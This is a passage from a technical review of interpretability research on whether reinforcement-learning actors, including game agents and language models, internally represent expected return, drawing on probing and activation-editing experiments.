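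We can't tell from these scores whether good actors need to represent return. DCPG trains its actor's layers to predict return and IDAAC trains its actor's layers to lose much of the relevant information, yet both do far better than PPO on levels they weren't trained on.

### Image encoders trained by the critic

Soft actor-critic agents that learn from images share layers in a more one-sided way. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained such agents on simulated robots, using a method called SAC-AE. The image encoder, which turns camera images into features, holds over 90% of the agent's parameters. The actor and critic share its convolutional layers, but SAC-AE blocks the actor's gradient before it reaches them, so only the critic's loss and a loss for reconstructing the image from the features train these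 layers.

Blocking the actor's gradient from the shared layers improved results considerably. In soft actor-critic, the actor's loss contains the critic's $Q$, which depends on those layers. An actor update that reached them would change the critic's estimate as well as the action, and could lower the loss by raising the estimate for an image without improving the action.

Yarats and colleagues argue that the critic's gradient is enough, because soft actor-critic's ideal policy is a function of $Q$. That argument wouldn't work for a critic that estimates only $V$. On the assembly line, an ideal $V$ critic's features don't show whether the current part is defective, but a $Q$ critic's features must, because accepting a defective part and rejecting it have different values.

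*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduces DrQ, which drops SAC-AE's reconstruction loss, so the convolutional layers learn from the critic alone. To prevent overfitting, DrQ randomly shifts each training image by up to four pixels. After 500,000 steps, it scored higher than SAC-AE on all six tasks. On a walking task, it scored 921, against 858 for SAC-AE and 964 for an agent that received the robot's exact state instead of images. An actor can therefore perform very well with visual features learned entirely by predicting $Q$.

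A probe for return may fail even on these shared layers, because the critic combines their features with the action and passes them through several more layers before it outputs $Q$. The actor also has its own layers after the shared ones, and these learn only from the actor's loss. As in ordinary soft actor-critic, that loss contains no signal about the overall level of return. The actor's own layers therefore receive features rich in information about return but can discard it, which makes them the better place to probe.

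Yarats and colleagues probed their encoders for the positions and speeds of a running robot's joints, rather than for return. These were easy to read with a linear probe when the encoder had learned to reconstruct images, and much harder when it hadn't. Training on reward alone seems to have left less of the robot's physical state in an easily readable form, though the agent trained this way also ran much worse.

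### Language models

Sharing a network is attractive for language models because a second copy takes a lot of memory and compute. A language model is also already pretrained, so it needs less help from a critic to learn useful features. As of 2026, designers use several arrangements.

*ADAPT* (2026) trains a multimodal model to navigate dark industrial sites using sound and depth images. It attaches a small value head to the actor but blocks the head's gradient from the rest of the model to avoid interference, especially while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. The value head therefore works like a probe, using the actor's features without changing them. If such a head predicted return well, the information in those features must have come from the input, pretraining or the actor's own training rather than from the value loss.

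Other systems use separate networks for the actor and critic. *TPPO* (2026) trains its critic for 200 steps with the actor held fixed, then trains both together. *S3AC* (2026) pretrains its critic on responses from models of different strengths, then gives it five times the actor's learning rate and two passes over each batch instead of one. It also reports that the critic's gradients were much larger than the actor's and that, early in training, they came mostly from the new value head.

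Those large gradients are a problem because training programs usually cap the overall size of a gradient. If the value head's gradient is 50 and the rest of the critic's is 1, a cap of 1 shrinks both about fiftyfold, and the rest of the critic hardly learns. *S3AC* raises the critic's cap to 10. In a shared network with a single cap, the value head's gradient could shrink the actor's updates too.

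*Learning While Deploying* (2026) applies a similar separation to robots controlled by large vision-language models. The robots receive only the actor, while the critics stay on a central computer. Online training updates only the part of the actor that generates movements, so it can't add information about return to the frozen vision-language layers. However, an earlier offline stage trains the whole actor.

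A separate critic can be smaller than the actor. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using critics smaller than the actor. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide an actor with 8 billion but not one with 14 billion. The average of two such critics' estimates could guide the larger actor.

The second critic helped only if its errors differed from the first critic's. Two critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data give nearly identical estimates, so averaging them achieves little. Liu and colleagues therefore split the responses to each prompt between the two critics, so that both train on every prompt but on different responses. They also skip actor updates on the 20% of tokens where the critics' estimates are closest, reasoning that little is left to learn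 there.

With two critics of 4 billion parameters each, the 14-billion-parameter actor scored on average about 3 points higher than with GRPO. The method used about 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-sized critic, and each training step was about 20 seconds faster. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, so the size at which a critic becomes too small may differ in other model families.

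A language model needs to be large to write the answer, but a much smaller critic can judge well enough how the answer is going. The reverse was often true in simulated control tasks, where Mysore and colleagues could make the actor far smaller than its critic. The large language model very likely could make an estimate similar to its critic's, but no loss trains it to do so when the two networks are separate.

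## Do policy networks use an internal estimate of return to choose actions?

In the game-playing networks that researchers have studied most closely, changing an internal representation of a location or a planned route changes what the agent does. None of these experiments has found an actor that chooses between actions by comparing estimates of return. The closest is an agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. It chooses between possible routes by how strongly its network activates each one. The more strongly activated route usually has the higher return, but the strength of activation doesn't measure return.

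### Why edit a network?

A layer can contain a quantity that the agent's decisions don't depend on, as in the assembly-line example, so researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They can replace an activation with zero or its average, swap in the activation from a different situation, or add a chosen vector to it. Any of these edits can change behaviour just by disrupting the network, so good experiments also test random edits of the same size, or the same edit elsewhere in the network. The most convincing results are specific changes that the researchers predicted, such as an agent walking to a spot they had picked.

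If an actor chooses between options by comparing their estimated returns, raising the estimate for one option should make the actor more likely to choose it, while raising all the estimates equally should not affect its choice. In the earlier quiz example, where the agent can leave with the prize on the screen, raising its estimate of the return from continuing should make it refuse larger prizes than it did before.

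### Steering an agent's plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. The DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network that plays the game well. Its memory has three layers of 32 grids, called channels, which line up with the squares of the board. The network updates this memory three times before each move. Researchers train it with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and give it no planning procedure or model of the game's rules. Even so, DRC agents solve more levels if they are made to wait before moving, which suggests that they use the time to plan.

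Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves by training linear probes on the agent's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes on the raw observation, although most used only the 32 activations at that square. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps.

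They then built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

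| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success varied enormously between random vectors, so some of them must have worked in many levels. The probe vectors were much more reliable, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour.

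The agent therefore uses its plans, but we can't infer from this how it picks one. Bush and colleagues define planning to include evaluating plans by their predicted consequences. Their evidence for evaluation is a set of examples in which the decoded plan switches from a blocked route to an open one, or assigns boxes to different targets. But the network only needs to detect the obstacle to drop a blocked route. The steering experiment also can't show whether the agent compares the returns of two routes, because the edit removes the short route from the plan.

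### How the network builds a path

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the algorithm inside another DRC agent. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels" that store future moves. A typical one is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Some store moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others up to 50, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down from it.

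To test whether these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the channels' memory by replacing their activations with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

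Edits meant to change the agent's action succeeded 98.9% and 99.7% of the time when made to the two groups of channels that hold the next action. Those channels come just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly. Edits to the channels that store the boxes' routes succeeded 86.3% of the time, and this result is more informative about planning.

The network builds a route roughly as follows:

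1. It marks short path segments that lead away from the boxes and, working backwards, from the targets.
2. Its convolutions extend each segment one square at a time. They extend it straight ahead more strongly than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activation, which stops the extension. Negative activation can also spread back along a path that has hit a dead end, weakening it so that another branch takes over.
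4. At each square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another until only the strongest direction remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by forcing the negative activations at a wall to be positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same edit stopped the neighbouring part of a path from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative activations in those channels have other uses, including the competition in the fourth step. When they deleted the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both competing routes stayed active.

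Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension patterns, and most also developed the competition between directions.

### Is a path's strength an estimate of return?

Taufeeque and colleagues mostly describe these activations as analogous to a value function, but they refer to a value function in their title and say in their discussion that the network has learned one. The activations do resemble a value function. The network has a number for each direction at each square, much as $Q$ has a number for each action in each state. Information that a path ends badly travels back to its beginning, and the network picks the direction with the highest number.

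However, the numbers leave out part of the reward. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 at every step. Suppose one box is left and it can reach its target in either 7 pushes or 13. If we ignore discounting and any steps spent walking around the box, the returns are $11 - 0.7 = 10.3$ and $11 - 1.3 = 9.7$. An accurate estimate of return would be 0.6 higher for the short route.

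Taufeeque and colleagues tested a choice between routes of these lengths. When they wrote both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how quickly and strongly each route connected, not on its total length. In normal play, routes grow from nothing at the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first. The agent therefore tends to choose the route with the higher return without having an estimate of either route's return.

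A path's strength also depends on how far the signal has travelled. On boards much larger than the training ones, the activations fade before the path is complete, and the agent fails. For example, it can solve a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 lets it solve the same kind of level up to 25 × 25. This fading stops the network from finding a route at all, so it differs from discounting, although both increase with distance.

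Path strength is best described as a preference between plans, combined with a check that they are feasible. It isn't an overall value of the state, because the network plans for each box separately, and the strength of one box's path doesn't measure the reward still to come from the others.

The critic's estimate may well be calculated from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head counts the active squares in the path channels. This fits the earlier finding that the number of squares the agent is about to step on almost fully determines the critic's output in this kind of network. If they are right, the network plans first and estimates return afterwards, which is the reverse of what the internalization hypothesis predicts. The value head's output doesn't feed back into the memory, so it can't affect later moves.

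The account is incomplete, though. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. An estimate of return could still play a part in those choices.

### Cheese in a maze

An agent can also be competent because it represents where its target is. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that another team had trained with PPO to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This behavior is a standard example of goal misgeneralization.

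Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that are active at the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes and looked at the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. This action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

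A much smaller edit could redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at the position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

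One result suggests that these edits changed where the cheese seemed to be, rather than how much reward the agent expected from it. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector had represented expected reward, adding it should have made the cheese more attractive. The lack of effect makes more sense if the vector mainly represents the presence of cheese at a location, because adding it would then give the later layers no new information.

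The agent's choices also depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even when that distance doesn't affect the return. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. The agent can't walk through walls, so once the number of steps is fixed, the straight-line distance makes no difference to the return. The agent could still be using a bad estimate of return that treats visually close cheese as quickly reachable, but a simpler explanation is that nearby cheese activates the cheese-seeking part of the network more strongly.

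### When progress looks like return

A successful edit can also be misleading. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a PPO agent that plays Heist, a game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. As the agent collects these items, one channel's average activation rises from −12.6 to −0.8. Discounted return also rises as the agent gets closer to finishing, so a probe for return would probably work well on this channel.

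Editing the activations also changes the agent's behaviour. In a test maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time, and it could still find its way around. The edit makes the activations resemble those of a later stage in the game, when the green key is next, so progress through the game is enough to explain the result. As with the countdown clock, progress and return lie along the same direction, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses its expected return to choose a target.

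The thesis summary warns that such edits may work through mechanisms the network doesn't normally use, since many of the edits needed activations far outside the usual range. Setting activations to zero provides better evidence because zero is within that range. When the researcher zeroed the activations in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm. This supports the idea that the network marks regions the agent still has to visit.

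### Objects that affect both heads

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began their analysis with the critic's output. They trained a PPO agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the critic estimates the time-discounted probability of getting it.

One study used a method called integrated gradients, which divides the critic's estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. For example, if the estimate is 0.7 and would be 0.8 with all the activations at zero, the method might split the difference of −0.1 into +0.1 from a coin and −0.2 from a buzzsaw. Grouping these contributions across many images gave features that mostly corresponded to objects in the game. The same method can trace the action probabilities back to these objects.

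Hilton and colleagues then removed individual features by editing the next layer's weights so that those features no longer affected its output. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Failures from buzzsaws | Failures from left-moving enemies | Failures from right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
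| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had specific effects. The rise in the last column is unsurprising because enemies can turn around. The agent wasn't completely blind to buzzsaws, since making them invisible on the screen raised the failure rate to 32.20%.

The researchers found these features through their effect on the critic's estimate, and removing them changed what the agent did. This does not establish that the actor uses the estimate, because the estimate and the nine action scores come from a single final layer, and removing the buzzsaw feature takes information away from both. The action head could be using the buzzsaw's position to time a jump while the value head uses it to predict failure.

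The critic's estimate can change suddenly without affecting the agent's behaviour, as Hilton and colleagues saw in two cases. In one, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a shape in the background looked like a coin next to a wall. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted one time step. These are only two cases, and the best action may have been the same anyway.

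### Testing for return directly

Locations and plans explain much, but not all, of how these agents act. Swapping the cheese's location left the agent's decision unchanged in 60% of cases, and the Sokoban agent still solved some levels after losing the memory in its path channels. But none of the experimental results requires a single number for expected return to explain the remaining behavior.

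The choice of games may be part of the reason. None of them lets the agent stop and take a known reward, so a good player has to rank routes and targets but has little need to estimate how much return to expect overall. A Sokoban agent would need that estimate if it could quit each puzzle for a reward shown on the screen, with the amount varying between puzzles. Researchers could then look for an internal estimate of the return from continuing and raise it. If the agent turned down larger rewards than before but kept pushing the boxes along the same routes, that would be good evidence that it used the estimate.

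The actor and critic share layers in the maze, Heist and CoinRun agents and in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent, whose DRC design Bush and colleagues also used. If an estimate of return in such a network affected the agent's actions, the critic's loss could still have produced it. Finding one in an actor with its own network would be stronger evidence that learning to act can produce such an estimate.

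Researchers have begun to test value representations in language models more directly, for example by deleting neurons that predict reward. The choice of edit matters here too, because later layers may not use the direction that best predicts value. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) therefore compares two kinds of edit to a language model's activations. One moves the activations along a value probe's direction, and the other copies how they naturally differ between better and worse actions. The paper also includes random edits of the same size as a control.

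## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning encode their expected reward?

A linear probe on a language model's activations can predict how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, often at least as well as a separate critic can. Models that have had no reinforcement learning already encode how hard a question is, so much of this information seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. There is no good evidence that a model gets an estimate of its expected reward from a critic, and it is unclear whether models use such an estimate to choose their words.

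### A language model as an actor

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward, in which a checker scores the finished response, typically giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With these rewards, the value of a state is the probability that the finished response will be correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Half of its responses start with a sound approach, which succeeds 90% of the time, and half start with a poor one, which succeeds 30% of the time. The value is 0.6 at the end of the prompt, then rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.3 once the model has chosen an approach.

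A model that encoded only how hard the question is for it would encode the initial 0.6 but not the later changes. An estimate that was updated as the response developed would be closer to what a critic is supposed to provide.

### POISE: a critic made from the actor's activations

To avoid training a critic, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, but a batch of fixed size then covers fewer prompts. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replace the critic with a linear probe on the actor, a method they call POISE (policy optimization with internal state value estimation).

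POISE samples two responses to each prompt. For each response, the probe receives three kinds of input:

- the activations of one middle layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt
- the activations of the same layer, averaged over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning
- the average entropy (randomness) of the model's token probabilities

The program fits the probe to predict the reward of the *other* response to the same prompt, so the probe learns to estimate the prompt's value rather than grade the response it receives.

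Each response's baseline also comes from the other response. If the probe outputs 0.7 for response A and 0.6 for response B, and only A is right, A's advantage is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and B's is $0 - 0.7 = -0.7$. The responses swap baselines because a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, which here is the whole response.

Suppose a model writes cautiously half the time and confidently half the time, and is right 50% of the time in both styles. The probe outputs 0.4 for cautious responses and 0.6 for confident ones, because cautious writing has higher entropy. If each response's baseline were its own probe output, cautious responses would have an average advantage of +0.1 and confident ones −0.1, so training would make the model more cautious even though cautious responses are no more accurate. When the baseline comes from the other response, it averages 0.5 for both styles and the bias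 disappears. In a test on mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues found that using each response's own probe output as its baseline reduced average accuracy from 50.1% to 40.7%.

In their main experiments, they trained two models on 92,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. The table shows average scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
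|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other response | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | Average reward of the group | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | Separate critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | Probe on the actor | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beat PPO by less than one point on both models, and PPO did better in some domains. The result is still striking because POISE used a linear probe in place of a critic with billions of parameters. Its critic takes its information from the actor, which reverses the usual relationship.

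### Where does the probe's accuracy come from?

Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with a critic on five datasets and four models ranging from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. They trained both on 4,096 examples, then tested how well each predicted the model's average reward over eight responses to each new prompt. The probe had a lower error than the critic in 16 of the 20 comparisons and correlated better with the true averages in 18. For Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic.

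The comparison favours the probe, because the critic received only the prompt while the probe also received information about a finished response. Another experiment on mathematics problems with the same model shows how much this matters:

| Input to the probe | Correlation with average reward |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.49 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.78 |
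| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Both sets of activations and entropy | 0.83 |

Given only the prompt's activations, the linear probe reaches a correlation of 0.57, below the critic's 0.68. The experiments weren't identical, but they suggest that a critic can predict success from the question alone better than a linear probe can.

The entropy of the model's outputs gives a correlation of 0.78 by itself, without any information from the inner layers. A model that spreads its probability over many possible next tokens is often less likely to solve the problem, and the activations may partly reflect the same uncertainty. Using activations from layer 1 instead of layer 19 also lowered the full probe's correlation only from 0.834 to 0.807. The first layer has done very little processing, so most of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on an estimate that the model computes in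 its deeper layers.

The critics in this comparison were also sometimes very poor. On a coding dataset, the Qwen3-4B critic's correlation was only 0.06, perhaps because 4,096 examples were too few to train it. The benchmark comparison with PPO is a fairer test because the critic received each response as it was being generated and kept learning throughout training. The two methods had similar final results.

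### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested how few neurons, meaning coordinates of a layer's activations, are enough to predict a model's success. Their probe is a small nonlinear network that makes a prediction at every token. They trained it like a critic in temporal-difference learning, to match each prediction to the next one and the final prediction to the reward. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and tested the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to answer. Its accuracy hardly changed when less than 1% of the neurons remained, and they call these remaining neurons *value neurons*.

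The predictions were only moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues scored them by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of a response, the neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

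Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these neurons. They took a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
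| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Xu and colleagues repeated the test in layer 2 with questions that require the model to recall facts. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on one set and fell by 3.0 on another. They suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, since removing them damages reasoning but not recall.

A simpler explanation is that a long chain of reasoning gives a damaged network more chances to go wrong than a short factual answer does. If the damage caused a fatal error at one token in every 1,000, a 10-token answer would avoid it 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution only 61% of the time. The recall test was also mild, because it removed neurons from layer 2, where removing them harmed mathematics the least.

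Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. The probe might select different neurons if it were trained on different responses, and some of the neurons it selects may also have unusually large activations. Setting a very large activation to zero could disrupt the network regardless of what information the activation carries. They compared value neurons with four other groups of neurons that earlier research had identified as unusually large or influential. In layer 2, removing the most damaging of these groups reduced accuracy only to 65.8%. This makes the second confound less likely, but they still list it as unresolved. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

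Even without these confounds, the experiment would show only that the model's performance depends on the neurons. To show that the model uses them as an estimate of success, researchers would have to raise or lower the estimate and predict how behaviour changes. A model with a lower estimate might check its work more often or give up sooner. A fall in accuracy to 1.2% looks more like the result of damaging the network than of lowering its estimate.

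### Hard questions and failing answers

A prediction made from the activations at the end of the prompt can't show which of several responses to that prompt will succeed, because those activations are the same for all of them. Its accuracy comes entirely from differences between questions.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well using only task difficulty. A software agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Predicting failure from each task's failure rate alone gives an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task, the AUC is 0.5 because every attempt gets the same prediction.

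Across whole benchmarks, a predictor that used only difficulty reached an AUC of up to 0.945, and over 99.93% of the comparisons behind such scores were between different tasks or agents. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictions had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on the agents' activations were also weak early in an attempt. Predictions improved later in an attempt and were better for weaker agents.

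A prompt's value is the model's success rate on that question, so a probe that predicts this rate does predict value. But a probe's high accuracy across many questions doesn't show that the model tracks whether its current answer is likely to be correct.

Xu and colleagues have some evidence that language models encode their expected reward. They divided responses into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by sampling many continuations. They then trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph had changed that chance. They call the most important neurons for this probe *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In one example, a neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

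The average relationship was much weaker than this example suggests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.28, averaged over all layers, even though the test included only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. The best layers were still useful. When the probe chose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 67.3% for the next best method, which asked the model how likely each candidate was to be correct.

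### Critics that learn little more than the average

PPO's critic estimates the return at every token, so it could in principle teach an actor how well an answer is going. Chen and colleagues found that these estimates contain little such information. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and trained a critic on its responses to mathematics problems. They then checked the critic at about 5,000 points partway through responses, using 20 continuations from each point to estimate the true value.

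| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses to the same question | 0.164 |
| PPO critic, on new data | 0.161 |
| PPO critic, on the data it trained on | 0.152 |

The critic was hardly more accurate than the group average, which is the same at every point in a response. Its estimates were generally very close to that average. The critic had mostly learned how often the model answers each question correctly.

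Some of the error in each row comes from noise in the reference values. With 20 continuations and a true value of 0.5, even a perfect estimate would have an average error of about 0.09. The critic's improvement over the group average is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement than it appears, but it is still small. The experiment also used a small model with frozen weights, and a larger critic might learn more.

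Chen and colleagues propose two estimates that do change during a response. One of them, Numca, uses the numbers that appear in a solution as milestones. If 10 of 40 responses have reached the same set of numbers and 8 of those 10 end with the right answer, Numca gives that point a value of 0.8, whatever the overall average is. Numca's error was 0.136 on the mathematics problems, but it did no better than the group average on science questions, where numbers are rarer.

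Hista uses the model's activations instead. It averages the final rewards of the sampled responses, giving more weight to those whose activations resemble the current ones. Chen and colleagues report that Hista was more accurate than both the group average and the critic in every domain they tested. An actor's activations can therefore help predict success in ways that its critic's output does not.

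Hista gets its information about success from the rewards of the other responses and uses activations only to find responses at a similar stage. Numca does something similar by comparing numbers in the text. Activations that represented only the meaning of the solution so far could work equally well for Hista, so its use of activations doesn't show that they contain an estimate of success.

### Does the information come from pretraining?

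A model that has read a lot of mathematics may be able to recognize a hard problem without ever being rewarded for solving one. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested this with linear probes on 60 models. For competition mathematics and coding, the probes predicted difficulty ratings based on human performance. The table shows rank correlations for three pretrained models and for the same models after further training to follow instructions.

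| Model | Mathematics, pretrained | Mathematics, further trained | Coding, pretrained | Coding, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Pretraining was enough for mathematics. Further training helped with coding, but companies use several methods at this stage, so we can't attribute the gain to reinforcement learning.

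Lugoloobi and Russell then followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, which has no critic. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed as accurate or improved. They also trained probes on ratings derived from how often other language models had solved a set of easier problems, and those probes became less accurate, by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. These results come from a single training run. Neither rating measures the model's own chance of success, which changed as it learned.

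An unchanging representation of difficulty could still explain how POISE's probe stayed accurate during training. Suppose a model initially solves easy questions 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and later solves them 95% and 60% of the time. POISE refits the probe at every step, so the probe can map the same information about difficulty to the new success rates. A more informative test would fit a probe before reinforcement learning and leave it unchanged. If its predictions rose along with the model's success rate, the model would be representing its own chance of success and not just the difficulty of the question.

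Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by looking for value neurons in the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B and in two models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. When they kept the top 1% of neurons, the pretrained model shared about 44% of its value neurons with one trained model and 45% with the other. Random selection would give about 1%. This supports the pretraining explanation, but if the probe tends to select neurons with large activations, that alone might explain the overlap.

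Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether changing a model's representation of difficulty affects its behaviour. Shifting the model's activations towards "easy" made its responses shorter and more accurate, while shifting them towards "hard" made its responses longer. We would expect this if the model used an estimate of difficulty to decide how long to think. But in one example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, and the shift towards "easy" made it write code and find the right answer. The shift may therefore work by preventing repetition or encouraging the use of code. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would help separate these explanations.

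### Can reinforcement learning attach new meaning to old representations?

A model can't learn from pretraining which of two arbitrary symbols will earn a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han and colleagues trained language models to navigate a maze of emoji. One emoji gave a positive reward, another a negative reward, and each ordinary step a small penalty. They compared the models' activations on routes that ended in reward or punishment, and used the differences to construct a vector for each outcome.

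The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it resembled the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding it to the activations during unrelated tasks made the model describe its own state more negatively. *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of evidence about feelings in language models, reports that the same edits had this effect on models that had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already had a general representation of how well things are going, and that reinforcement learning connected the maze to that representation.

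If they are right, pretraining supplies a direction for success and failure, and reinforcement learning teaches the model which new situations belong at each end. But a direction that separates rewarded routes from punished ones doesn't necessarily measure how much reward the model expects. To test that, researchers could use mazes with several sizes of reward and check whether activations along the direction increase with the expected total reward.

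Robot policies can also develop information related to return without a reward. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned it to imitate demonstrations and trained linear probes to predict the fraction of the task's time remaining. The probes were accurate on successful demonstrations. When a robot got stuck, the probe's estimate fell behind the schedule of a typical successful attempt, which let them detect failures with an AUC of about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots.

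If finishing the task earned a reward, discounted return would rise as the time remaining fell, so a probe for return would probably succeed too. But the robot learned about progress by copying actions, without a critic estimating return.

### Is there a sign of the critic's estimate?

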